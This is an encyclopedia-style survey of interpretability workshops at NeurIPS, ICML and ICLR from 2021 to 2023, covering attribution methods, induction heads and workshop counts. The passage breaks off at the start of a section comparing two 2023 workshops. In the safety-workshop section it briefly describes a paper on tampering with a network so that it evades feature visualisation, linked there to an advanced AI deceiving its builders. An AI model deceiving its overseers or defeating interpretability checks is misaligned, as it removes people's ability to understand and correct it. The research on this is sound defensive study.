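# Interpretability without a dedicated workshop at machine learning conferences, 2021–2023

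## Interpretability research and how conference workshops work

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained machine learning model produces its outputs. Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training data, but an automatic training process sets the network's parameters, which can number in the billions, and nobody writes down what those parameters compute. Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of interpretability that explains a model's decisions to users, developers or regulators. Authors define these terms differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats XAI as the wider field, and uses "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside.

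Machine learning researchers present much of their work at three yearly conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each conference also hosts workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single subject. Its workshop chairs choose them from competing proposals. Interpretability had an uncertain place among these workshops between 2021 and 2023, though how uncertain depends on how one defines interpretability and what one counts as a workshop for it.

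### One sentence, explained three ways

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a pattern that such models complete. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model tends to continue with "sat on the mat". Interpretability researchers try to explain why the model predicts "sat".

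Much interpretability work answers such questions by attribution, which means identifying what is responsible for a model's behaviour. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training examples and to the model's internal components.

Input-feature attribution gives each token in the prompt a score. The plainest method hides one token and measures how far the probability of the output falls. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, write this as

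$$S(x_i) = q(y \mid X) - q(y \mid X_{\neg i}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the token $y$, $X$ is the whole prompt and $X_{\neg i}$ is the prompt without token $x_i$. Other methods use gradients: they measure how fast the output changes as one nudges the numbers that represent a token. For the cat sentence, a good method should pick out the earlier "cat sat" and the final "cat". Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found something close to this with number series in place of sentences. When a series contained recurring motifs, the earlier stretches that resembled the latest one had the most influence on the model's confidence in its next prediction.

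These scores are not always reliable. Ye and colleagues tested a recall task much like the cat sentence, in which the prompt lists pairs such as "g" with 3 and the model must then give the partner of "g". Some established methods frequently failed on it. The scores also apply to only one next-token prediction at a time. If the model has already written "sat on the" and is about to predict "mat", the highest scores may fall on words it has just produced. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) accepts that as a correct account of the single prediction, but calls it a fallacy to read the same scores as showing which words of the user's prompt led to the answer.

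Training-data attribution tries to trace a model's behavior to particular training examples rather than to the prompt. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for every document in a large corpus would take far too much compute. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They compare the direction in which a training example pushes the parameters with the direction that would improve a given prediction, and correct for the curvature of the training objective.

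For the cat sentence, the output would be a ranked list of training documents. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, give reason to expect repetitive text near the top of the list rather than text about cats and mats. They traced the training origins of the components that complete repeated sequences, rather than of any one output, and found highly repetitive material near the top: XML, LaTeX, and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". They then retrained small models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Deleting the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the components, while duplicating them made the components develop sooner. Deleting or duplicating random examples had almost no effect. All the models eventually reached similar scores, so the repetitive texts affected how soon the ability arose but not whether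 it arose.

Circuit analysis looks inside a model for circuits, small sets of network components that together carry out an identifiable behaviour. Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit that needs two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Suppose the text contains "cat sat" and later ends with "cat". A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before. A head in a later layer matches the final "cat" against those records, finds the match at "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head. They identify such heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the explanation applies well beyond this example.

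It also predicts that disabling the heads would destroy the behaviour, which researchers can test. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling every induction head reduced the prediction of synthetic sequences to chance in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and severely reduced it in a model with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, had causal support in their small models but mainly correlational support in their large ones.

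These answers are compatible, and a curious person might want all of them. The methods also overlap: Zhang and colleagues show that researchers in every branch use perturbations, gradients or linear approximations. But they trace input-feature attribution to XAI, training-data attribution to research on data, and component attribution to mechanistic interpretability, and they describe these communities as working largely in isolation. A general interpretability workshop is one of the few occasions where researchers from all three might meet.

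### The word "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. The first article, *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, uses the phrase "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". It defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features (properties of the input that the network detects) and the weighted connections between them. Its examples come from image recognition. In one, a neuron that responds to curves draws on simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, through strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve.

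Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps. A saliency map is a form of input-feature attribution that highlights the pixels that most affected a model's classification of an image. In 2020, most machine learning researchers understood interpretability to mean saliency maps, though several studies had already cast doubt on them. In posts quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah recalls that a senior colleague at Google Brain disliked saliency maps so much that the colleague dismissed all interpretability. He also recalls wanting a name that would get people who shared that view to take a second look.

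Mechanistic interpretability and saliency maps differ in method as well as reputation. In the June 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. A saliency map describes a network's behaviour near one input, while the network's parameters are a finite description of its behaviour on every input, if researchers can learn to read them.

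Since then the term has spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical use, for research that finds causal mechanisms among a model's intermediate representations, from a broad one, for any research that describes a model's internals. A study that merely correlates a neuron's activity with some property of the text is mechanistic only in the broad sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, requiring explanations to be causal and falsifiable. Others demand a complete causal path from input to output, which the induction-head account does not provide because it leaves unexplained how the model recognises a repeating pattern. The label can also refer to a community that developed separately from the natural language processing (NLP) researchers who were already studying language models by similar means. Gradient-based attribution, which Olah was distinguishing his work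 from, has returned as a tool of mechanistic research.

This drift affects any count of venues, because many workshops include papers that are mechanistic in the broad sense but few that are mechanistic in the narrow sense.

### Where a result can appear

An author with a new result can submit it to a conference's main track, a workshop or a journal, or post it on a preprint server or an internet forum. The main track's peer-reviewed papers make up the conference's published proceedings.

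| Route | Review | How people meet the work | Record | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | Full peer review | Poster or talk at the conference | Published proceedings | About half a year from submission to meeting |
| Workshop | Lighter peer review | Poster or talk, with time for discussion | Often no formal publication | About eleven weeks at NeurIPS 2023 |
| Journal | Full peer review, often in several rounds | Reading | Formal publication | Months, sometimes more than a year |
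| Preprint | None beyond basic screening | Reading | Citable but unreviewed | Days |
| Forum post | Readers' comments after posting | Reading and replying | A web page | Immediate |

In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023*, Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues suggested a paper submission date of 29 September and required organisers to send out decisions by 27 October, for workshops on 15 and 16 December. Organisers were to recruit enough reviewers to give each paper three reviews, with no reviewer handling more than three papers. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning that they do not formally publish accepted papers, so authors can submit the same work elsewhere later. However, Lin and colleagues told NeurIPS organisers to exclude work that had already appeared at another machine learning conference or was on that year's main programme. An interpretability paper already published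 at another machine learning conference was therefore ineligible for a NeurIPS workshop, even if it fitted the subject.

Forum posts are quick to publish but easy to lose from the scholarly record. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched research databases for mechanistic interpretability work, they found that much of it had appeared on blogs and forums, which the databases do not list. Distill fell between a journal and a website. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), a Distill article built around interactive diagrams, has a permanent identifier and a standard citation. Its acknowledgements include the participants in an open Distill chat group, which then had more than 600 members.

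A workshop can offer a young field something the main track cannot, partly because different people judge the work. A main-track referee assesses a finished paper by the standards of its field, but in 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate the results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, others wanted user studies, and Olah and colleagues proposed to study a network as a natural scientist studies an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could refute. A referee who expects a benchmark score may well reject a careful study of a single circuit. Workshop organisers recruit their own reviewers and set their own scope, so people who share a research programme can judge one another's work while the wider field still disagrees about standards.

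A workshop also brings people with a common interest together for seven to nine hours, whereas the main track places each accepted paper among many hundreds on other subjects. Lin and colleagues write that workshops exist to discuss unfinished work and form communities, and they credit good ones with clarifying the essential questions of a subfield and contrasting competing frameworks. A chat group of 600 people can do some of this, but mostly for those who already know it exists. Thousands of people who attend a conference for other reasons can find a workshop on its programme.

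Machine learning conferences hosted general interpretability workshops from 2016 to 2020. NeurIPS, for example, held a workshop on interpretable machine learning in complex systems in 2016 and a symposium on interpretable machine learning in 2017.

### What "no home" can mean

The statement that interpretability had no home at the three conferences between 2021 and 2023 could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

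The boldest claim is that the conferences hosted no workshop on interpretability at all. A single such workshop would refute it, and one on explainable AI would count, since explainable AI is part of interpretability.

A more modest claim is that no general interpretability workshop recurred, even if isolated events took place. Testing this means comparing programmes across years to see whether a workshop on the same broad subject returned. Workshops did not return automatically. At NeurIPS, for example, belonging to an established series neither helped nor hurt a proposal.

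The last claim is that mechanistic interpretability had no workshop of its own. This could be true even in a year with a thriving general interpretability workshop, and it is the claim most affected by changes in what "mechanistic" means. It also depends on the difference between a dedicated workshop, whose stated subject is interpretability, and a host workshop, which has another subject, such as safety or the theory of deep learning, but accepts interpretability papers. Twenty circuit papers at host workshops would show that researchers could present this work, but not that it had a dedicated workshop.

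## What the workshop programmes of 2021–2023 list

The three conferences' nine workshop programmes from 2021 to 2023 list more than 300 workshops. At least seven of those workshops were about interpretability or explanation. Three of the seven were editions of one series on healthcare, and none of the seven took place at ICLR.

### The counting rule and the table

A workshop counts if its title or official description gives its subject as the interpretability or explanation of models. It does not count if interpretability is only one of several listed aims, alongside privacy or fairness. Workshops on interpretability in a single field also count, although they cover only one application of interpretability and so are not dedicated workshops in the strict sense.

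A plain keyword search would return workshops on other subjects. ICLR's *Workshops* (2021), the conference's official programme page, includes a workshop whose organisers asked how to "interpret and explain" the results in scientific papers. At NeurIPS 2022, the workshop INTERPOLATE was about interpolation and InterNLP was about interactive learning.

ICLR and ICML publish programme pages with a description of each workshop. The evidence for the NeurIPS counts is weaker because they come from lists of titles that the workshop chairs announced before each conference and called preliminary. ICLR's records give an idea of how much such lists change. *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2022* (Behbahani and Marivate) listed 19 workshops, and the final programme added one on deep learning for code. *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues) listed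 26. The final schedule (ICLR, 2023) had 24, omitting one workshop on scientific discovery and one on social influence in language processing. None of these changes involved interpretability, so the NeurIPS lists are probably close to what took place.

| Programme | Record | Workshops | Workshops on interpretability or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2021 | Final programme | 28 | None |
| ICML 2021 | Individual workshops' pages | Not counted | *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (general); *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (applied) |
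| NeurIPS 2021 | Announced list | 60 | *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis* (general, with an emphasis on debugging) |
| ICLR 2022 | Final programme | 20 | None |
| ICML 2022 | Final programme | 33 | *2nd Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (applied) |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Announced list | 60 | None |
| ICLR 2023 | Final schedule | 24 | None |
| ICML 2023 | Official programme | At least 28 | *3rd Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (applied) |
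| NeurIPS 2023 | Announced list | 58 | *XAI in Action*; *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* (ATTRIB) |

The two entries for ICML 2021 are a minimum, since they come from the pages of individual workshops and not from the whole programme.

### The two explainable-AI workshops of 2021

On 23 July 2021, ICML hosted a workshop on the foundations of explainable AI. The organisers of ICML's *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021) wrote that the principles behind the success of deep networks were still largely missing, and that interpreting the networks' internal mechanisms had become a "compelling yet controversial topic". They set out six open problems:

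1. Explainable AI had no theoretical definition, and even single explanation tasks had no widely used formulation.
2. Nobody had a satisfactory formal account of the "semantics" that a network encodes.
3. Researchers had not worked out how to connect neural networks with symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit symbols and rules.
4. There was no settled way to tell whether an explanation was correct and trustworthy.
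5. Intuitive explanations, such as attribution scores, had no clear connection to a network's capacities, such as its ability to generalise to new data.
6. It was hard to use explanations to design better networks or to improve performance substantially.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers could have endorsed most of this list. Circuit analysis is one attempt to solve the second problem, so a paper on circuits would have been in scope. The fourth problem resembles the lack of agreed evaluation that Olah and colleagues had described the year before.

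The invited speakers came from several schools of explainable AI. Song-Chun Zhu spoke on how machines gain "justified trust" from people, and Klaus-Robert Müller, Wojciech Samek and Grégoire Montavon gave a joint talk called "Toward Explainable AI". Finale Doshi-Velez discussed concept bottlenecks, a design in which a model first predicts concepts that people can understand, then bases its final answer on them. Cynthia Rudin presented ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning, and Yan Liu covered interactions between input features. Mukund Sundararajan's title, "Analysis Not Explainability", suggests that the name of the field was open to dispute. Posters took up more than four hours of the day.

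Authors submitted extended abstracts of two to four pages and could publish the same work elsewhere afterwards. The workshop's paper list, *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021), has 39 entries. Many deal with attribution to input features or with counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to alter the model's decision. Five are about explaining graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links. Perhaps the closest to the Circuits thread is a paper by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, who asked how well feature visualisations (images generated to strongly activate a chosen unit in an image network) help people understand what causes that unit to activate. No title in the list contains "circuit" or "mechanistic". A few papers seem to have little to do with explanation, such as one on making adversarial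 examples (inputs designed to fool a model) that work across different models.

The year's other general workshop, *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis*, took place at NeurIPS on 14 December. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* (Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues, 2021) includes it in a preliminary list, and the workshop's page on the NeurIPS site has the schedule and video. The organisers focused on explainable AI for developers and researchers who already know a good deal about their models and need to find out what is wrong with them. They complained that people developed new models largely by trial and error, guided by aggregate scores and old benchmarks that revealed little about what a model could do. They also wanted to involve researchers from visual analytics, who build interactive displays for inspecting models.

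The call for papers on the XAI4Debugging (2021) workshop site was much broader than the workshop's title. It invited new explanation methods for deep learning, even those with a purpose other than debugging, along with work on evaluating explanations, user studies and critiques of existing methods. The workshop therefore belongs with the general ones, though a strict reader might call it applied.

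The organisers accepted 20 papers, six as talks and 14 as short spotlights, and published no proceedings. Regular submissions went through double-blind review and could be up to nine pages long, compared with four at the ICML workshop. A mentoring track paired young researchers with experienced ones, and another track let students present their research plans.

Several of the 20 papers studied the internals of networks. Antverg and Belinkov tried to interpret and control the language model BERT through individual neurons, Alsallakh and colleagues debugged the internals of image networks, and Yuan and colleagues traced how information flows through vision transformers. All three are mechanistic in the broad sense. Jacob Andreas gave an invited talk on describing a network's internal features in ordinary language. Other contributions were closer to the older debate about saliency maps. Gal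 Yona revisited a well-known set of sanity checks for them, and Julius Adebayo spoke about how hard it is to detect a model's reliance on spurious signals using explanations produced after training.

Some people appeared at more than one of these events. Himabindu Lakkaraju gave invited talks on reliable explanations at the debugging workshop and at that year's healthcare workshop, and co-authored five papers at the ICML explainable-AI workshop. Samek spoke at ICML and served on the programme committee of the debugging workshop. Olah, Cammarata, Olsson and Elhage do not appear among the speakers or authors at any of the three. Their absence fits Zhang and colleagues' picture of separate communities, but it does not show whether the mechanistic researchers stayed away by choice, had papers rejected, or never heard about the calls.

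### The healthcare series

Interpretability in medicine was the only subject that returned every year. The first workshop on it, ICML's *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, took place on a Friday in July 2021, the same day as ICML's general workshop on explainable AI. Its organisers argued that explanations would help physicians trust predictions and so help hospitals adopt the models. They were interested in explaining the predictions of opaque models and in building models around medical knowledge, so that the models' workings would be closer to clinical reasoning.

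The first edition had 39 papers, eight of them presented as talks. Kim, Zhou and Lipton compared where radiologists looked on a chest X-ray with what a saliency map highlighted. Jin, Li and Hamarneh evaluated saliency maps on medical images that combine several types of scan. Blumer and colleagues interpreted a network's predictions about retinal images with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. This work is also mechanistic in the broad sense. The programme also included a network for segmenting medical images and a system for recognising the stages of surgery in video, which contribute more to medical machine learning than to interpretability.

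The organisers continued the series with only small changes. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare (IMLH)* reused most of the first description and added public health and computational biology to its target fields. The organisers expected about 150 people at the third edition, on 28 July 2023. Its site, ICML's *3rd Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare (IMLH)* (2023), announced four paper prizes and five travel awards for students.

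Yuyin Zhou, Xiaoxiao Li and Yifan Peng helped organise all three editions. Eight of the ten organisers in 2023 had also organised the 2022 workshop. One of them, Weina Jin, joined after presenting the paper on saliency maps in 2021. A general interpretability workshop would have needed a similar group willing to write a new proposal each year.

ICML's chairs accepted the series, which tied interpretability to medicine, three years in a row. This is evidence that the lack of a general workshop was not due to conference chairs considering interpretability an unsuitable subject. They may still have found a general proposal too broad, or received none they liked.

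### The near misses at ICLR and ICML

ICLR's zeros depend more on the counting rule than the other results do. Several of its workshops included interpretability without making it their subject. In 2021, the organisers of *Responsible AI* named it as one of four ideals, with safety, robustness and fairness, and planned invited talks on it. A workshop on oceans and climate change listed interpretability and explainability among its topics.

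The closest cases came in 2022. ICLR's *PAIR^2Struct* has interpretability in its full title, but as one of five principles, with privacy, accountability, robustness and reasoning. Its organisers wanted to study how these principles affect one another in models that work with structured data such as graphs and images. ICLR's *Workshops* (2022) also includes *AI for Earth and Space Science*, a returning workshop whose special focus that year was model interpretability. Interpretability was the focus of only that edition, whereas it is the permanent subject of the healthcare series. A looser rule could add both workshops to the table, giving ICLR two entries, though neither is a workshop on interpretability in general or on mechanistic interpretability.

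The ICLR 2023 workshop closest to interpretability was *Mathematical and Empirical Understanding of Foundation Models* (ME-FoMo). Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many tasks. The organisers defined "understanding" liberally, to include anything from reports of interesting phenomena to theories of them. Work explaining a model's internal computation could fit, but so could much work that doesn't explain any particular output. ICLR also hosted a workshop on time series in health, whose organisers encouraged "interpretable, and explainable approaches" so that medical experts would get more than a prediction.

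The pattern at ICML was similar. Apart from the healthcare workshop, ICML's *Workshops* (2022) mentions explainability in the descriptions of workshops on adversarial machine learning, human-machine teams and responsible decision-making, each time as one concern among several. ICML's *Workshops* (2023) mentions explanation in narrower settings. The organisers of a workshop on counterfactual reasoning named explainability as one application of their methods. Another workshop covered duality, a mathematical technique for restating a problem in an equivalent or closely related form. Its organisers thought duality could help explain models by measuring how sensitive they are to certain perturbations.

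ICML had a workshop on a mathematical principle with a possible use in explanation, but no general workshop on explanation. This is suggestive, but programmes list only accepted proposals, so the chairs may have rejected an interpretability workshop or nobody may have proposed one.

### The gap between December 2021 and December 2023

The next general workshops on interpretability or explanation in these programmes were at NeurIPS 2023, two years after the debugging workshop. The only entries in between are the second and third healthcare workshops. Olsson and colleagues published their account of induction heads during this gap, in 2022.

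The NeurIPS 2022 list is the most important evidence for the gap. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists 60 titles, one marked as cancelled. Four have "reinforcement learning" in the name and three are about graph learning, but none contains "interpretability", "explanation" or any variant of those words. The most closely related were probably *Understanding Deep Learning Through Empirical Falsification*, part of a series on ideas that fail to work as expected, and the workshops on machine learning safety and on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning.

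Sedghi and colleagues reported accepting 63 workshops, 48 in person and 15 online, but their list has 44 in-person titles and 16 online ones, so at least three accepted workshops are missing. One of these could have been about interpretability, though it seems unlikely that the list happened to omit the only workshop on the subject.

The gap in dedicated interpretability workshops ended with two at NeurIPS 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) lists *XAI in Action*, on applications of explainable AI, and ATTRIB, on attributing model behaviour. Neither workshop had "mechanistic" in its title.

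### Which of the three claims survive

ICML hosted a general explainable-AI workshop in July 2021, so the strongest claim, that the three conferences hosted no interpretability workshop at all, is false. This holds even if every applied or borderline entry in the table is excluded.

The programmes better support the claim that no general workshop recurred. Neither ICML's explainable-AI workshop nor the NeurIPS debugging workshop returned in 2022 or 2023. The healthcare workshop did recur, but it was an applied series. Explainable AI as a broad subject returned to NeurIPS in 2023 after missing a year, but its workshops were occasional and had different titles and aims. Someone finishing a paper on attribution in early 2022 could not count on finding one of them that year.

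The table supports the claim for mechanistic interpretability with little qualification, since it lists no workshop about reverse-engineering networks. The word "mechanistic" appears in ICLR's descriptions from 2021 and 2022, but it refers to models of the ocean and to the workings of biological systems. Even in the broad sense of the word, the table lists no workshop dedicated to the field. The 2021 workshops accepted some papers on neurons and internal representations, but their organisers presented those papers as part of explainable AI.

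Titles and descriptions are a poor measure of how much interpretability work a workshop contained. They can exaggerate the amount, as with the surgical videos at the healthcare workshop, or hide it, especially at NeurIPS, where the lists give no descriptions. A workshop on safety may have accepted a dozen papers about the internals of language models while one on "understanding" accepted none. The lists of accepted papers would show how much interpretability work each workshop contained.

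## Interpretability papers in trustworthy-ML, safety and science-of-deep-learning workshops

NeurIPS 2022 had no dedicated interpretability workshop, so workshop papers on interpretability had to go to workshops on other topics. ML Anthology's *NeurIPSW 2022* (2022), an index of papers from that year's workshops, has 1,722 entries, an average of just under 30 per workshop.

The organisers' descriptions are a poor guide to which workshops accepted interpretability papers. NeurIPS's *Workshops* (2022), the official programme page, covers both in-person and online workshops, and at least three of its descriptions mention interpretability or explainability. The organisers of a robotics workshop invited papers on "explainable robot learning", those of a workshop on causal and symbolic AI called deep networks' lack of interpretability a hindrance, and those of a workshop on graph learning in industry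 thought graphs made models easier to explain. Neither word appears in the descriptions of *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML) or the *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, but both workshops accepted interpretability papers, and the safety workshop accepted one of the best-known circuit papers of the period.

In the counts below, a paper is an interpretability paper if its main purpose is to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, or to test a method of doing so. This excludes papers that use a model's internals for some other purpose. It also excludes some papers whose titles suggest interpretability. For example, a NeurIPS 2022 paper on attributing changes in a model's performance to shifts in its data is excluded because it explains a drop in accuracy rather than an output. "Mechanistic" has its narrow sense here, which requires a search for causal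 mechanisms.

### Interpretability as a safety topic

The organisers of the safety workshop divided their subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks. They defined monitoring as detecting anomalies and malicious use, and "discovering unintended model functionality". They placed interpretability under monitoring because it could help people understand the goals and reasoning of advanced AI systems. Monitoring also included anomaly detection and research on Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a network shows only under particular conditions.

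The organisers also offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their results related to existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Researchers who had found a new circuit in a model therefore had a financial reason to explain how it might be relevant to that risk.

*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety MLAISU W49*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, briefly summarises 15 of the papers. Two of them meet the counting rule. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2 small, which is mechanistic in the narrow sense. The other paper presents a way to manipulate a network so that it evades feature visualisation, a technique that uses generated images to show what activates a unit.

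The newsletter's writers picked the 15 papers that most interested them, including one by a colleague, so two in 15 is not an estimate for the whole workshop.

The feature-visualisation paper illustrates what a safety audience wanted to know. The year before, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues had studied how well feature visualisation helps people understand a network, assuming that the network had not been altered to mislead them. The safety paper dropped that assumption and examined whether the technique still works when somebody has tampered with the network, since a method that helps people understand ordinary networks can still fail in that case. The newsletter's writers suggested that the result might matter if an advanced AI tried to deceive the people who built it.

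A third paper in the newsletter falls just outside the rule. It detects adversarial attacks by comparing how an input propagates through the model with how inputs normally do. The method uses the network's internals, so it has something in common with mechanistic interpretability in the broad sense, but its purpose is to flag attacks, and it can be useful without anyone knowing why the model gave its answer. The paper was as relevant to a workshop on monitoring as a circuit analysis would have been, and perhaps more so.

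Authors did not have to adopt the workshop's framing, however. The abstract that Wang and colleagues submitted mentions neither safety nor monitoring, so at least in this case the organisers made the connection to safety. The abstract presents the circuit as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible, and it could have been submitted almost unchanged to a workshop on the science of deep learning.

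### Interpretability as a part of trustworthiness

On the workshop's site, TSRML (2022), the organisers raised concerns about models already doing harm by discriminating against marginalised groups, leaking medical records, or acting as "blackboxes" whose results nobody can predict or explain. They listed the workshop's topics as "fairness, transparency, interpretability, privacy, robustness, etc." NeurIPS's *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* lists the communities they most wanted to bring together as security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning, but does not include interpretability researchers.

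The talks reflected these priorities. TSRML's *Schedule* (2022) lists six contributed talks, which the organisers chose from the accepted papers. Four were about robustness or attacks, one was about privacy, and one was about explanation, but none was about mechanistic interpretability. One of the eight invited speakers was Been Kim, who is known for interpretability research and also sat on the closing panel.

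Slack and colleagues (2022) gave the talk on explanation, presenting *TalkToModel*, a system that lets people ask questions about a machine learning model in ordinary language and answers them in conversation. They reported that it explained models more effectively than existing systems, and called it a new category of tool for practitioners. This is explainable AI in the sense of explanations for users, and it succeeds if people who rely on a model can find out what they want to know about it. Wang and colleagues were not writing for such users, and judged their explanation by how well it matched the network. The two papers appeared on the same day at the same conference, but in different workshops, and little in either programme would have brought the two groups together.

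The submission rules suited people who hoped to publish elsewhere. In TSRML's *Call for Papers* (2022), the organisers made the workshop non-archival and allowed submissions that were under review at another workshop or conference, but not work already presented at a machine learning conference. They recommended a maximum of six pages and promised double-blind review. Papers were due by 5 October and authors were due to hear back by 23 October, so a researcher could get reviews of an unfinished interpretability project in under three weeks and still submit it to a conference's main track.

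ICLR 2023 had a similar workshop on trustworthy and reliable large-scale models, where Foote and colleagues presented Neuron to Graph, a method that builds graphs describing what activates a neuron. Trustworthiness workshops were therefore open to mechanistic work as well as to tools for users, although none of the papers selected for talks at TSRML were mechanistic.

### Interpretability as a science of deep learning

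The organisers of a second group of workshops were interested in why deep learning works. They said less about users or risks, and a finding could be worth presenting simply because it explained something networks do.

The 2022 edition of *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* was subtitled *Understanding Deep Learning Through Empirical Falsification*. Its focus on falsification, which means testing a claim by looking for evidence that would prove it wrong, was close to Olah and colleagues' call two years earlier for refutable claims. A paper showing that a plausible account of a circuit was wrong would have suited the workshop well. ICLR's ME-FoMo was even more permissive, because its organisers defined "understanding" liberally. *Mathematics of Modern Machine Learning* (M3L), at NeurIPS 2023, had the narrowest title of the three, which suggests more room for mechanistic work with a mathematical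 account of what a network has learned than for a careful description of one neuron.

Chen and colleagues' later finding that repetitive training text makes induction heads develop sooner illustrates the difference between science and safety workshops. For a science workshop, this is a result in itself because it helps explain when an ability appears during training. A safety reviewer would more likely ask whether it could help predict or prevent the appearance of an unwanted ability, which the experiments on small models do not settle.

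The conference chairs were partly responsible for the breadth of these workshops. For ICLR 2023, Walcott-Bryant and colleagues tried to avoid workshops with "very similar or narrow topics". A workshop on understanding foundation models fits that policy better than one on circuits would have. Interpretability papers still reached the conference. ML Anthology's *ICLRW 2023* (2023) lists 398 workshop papers, including a case study by Martin, Chen and colleagues on using simulated user studies to evaluate explanations. ICLR had no dedicated interpretability workshop that year, so a workshop on another topic must have hosted this paper. It counts as interpretability under the rule, but it is not mechanistic.

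### What the online day meant for meeting people

Both NeurIPS 2022 workshops on safety and trustworthiness took place online on Friday 9 December, a week after the in-person workshops. Their organisers may have chosen this format. The chairs, Sedghi and colleagues, had asked workshop organisers which format they preferred, and a substantial number preferred to be online or would consider nothing else. An online workshop also helps people who cannot afford the trip or get a visa.

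The online format was a poor substitute for meeting in person, though, especially for a small field. Researchers who had travelled to the conference could drop in on *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* on 3 December out of curiosity, but they had to log in deliberately to attend TSRML six days later. The two online workshops also fell on the same day, so anyone interested in both had to divide their time. TSRML had two 50-minute poster sessions, compared with more than four hours of posters at ICML's explainable-AI workshop in 2021. Its organisers advertised an unofficial meet-up in New York for that evening, evidently to make up for the lack of a physical venue.

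People who worked on safety also met in person at the conference, but at events separate from the workshops where papers were presented. NeurIPS (2022) lists a social on machine learning safety in Room 394, organised by David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer. They invited participants to "meet peers who may have read your papers" and suggested model interpretability, among other topics, for conversation. The AI Safety Unconference (2022), a one-day event alongside the conference, had moderated discussion groups, one-to-one meetings and short talks. An interpretability researcher could make friends at either event, but both were for people who already thought of their work as AI safety, so someone who built explanation tools for doctors had little reason to go.

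For NeurIPS 2023 the chairs dropped the online day. Lin and colleagues required all workshops to meet in person, with a livestream for everyone else, because they thought this would give both audiences the best experience. Neither TSRML nor the safety workshop is in the list of 58 workshops for 2023. The nearest titles are *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* and *Regulatable ML*, which covered the gaps between machine learning research and regulation. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* returned with a new theme, the failure modes of foundation models. An author who had presented work on a circuit at the 2022 safety workshop had to find a different workshop in 2023, and could try one of the two new ones on explanation and attribution.

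## Two NeurIPS 2023 workshops compared: ATTRIB and XAI in Action

Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB) and XAI in Action took place in New Orleans on 15 and 16 December 2023, respectively. Their papers had little in common. ATTRIB accepted several papers about circuits and other internal parts of networks, while XAI in Action focused more on applying and evaluating explanations.

### What the organisers asked for

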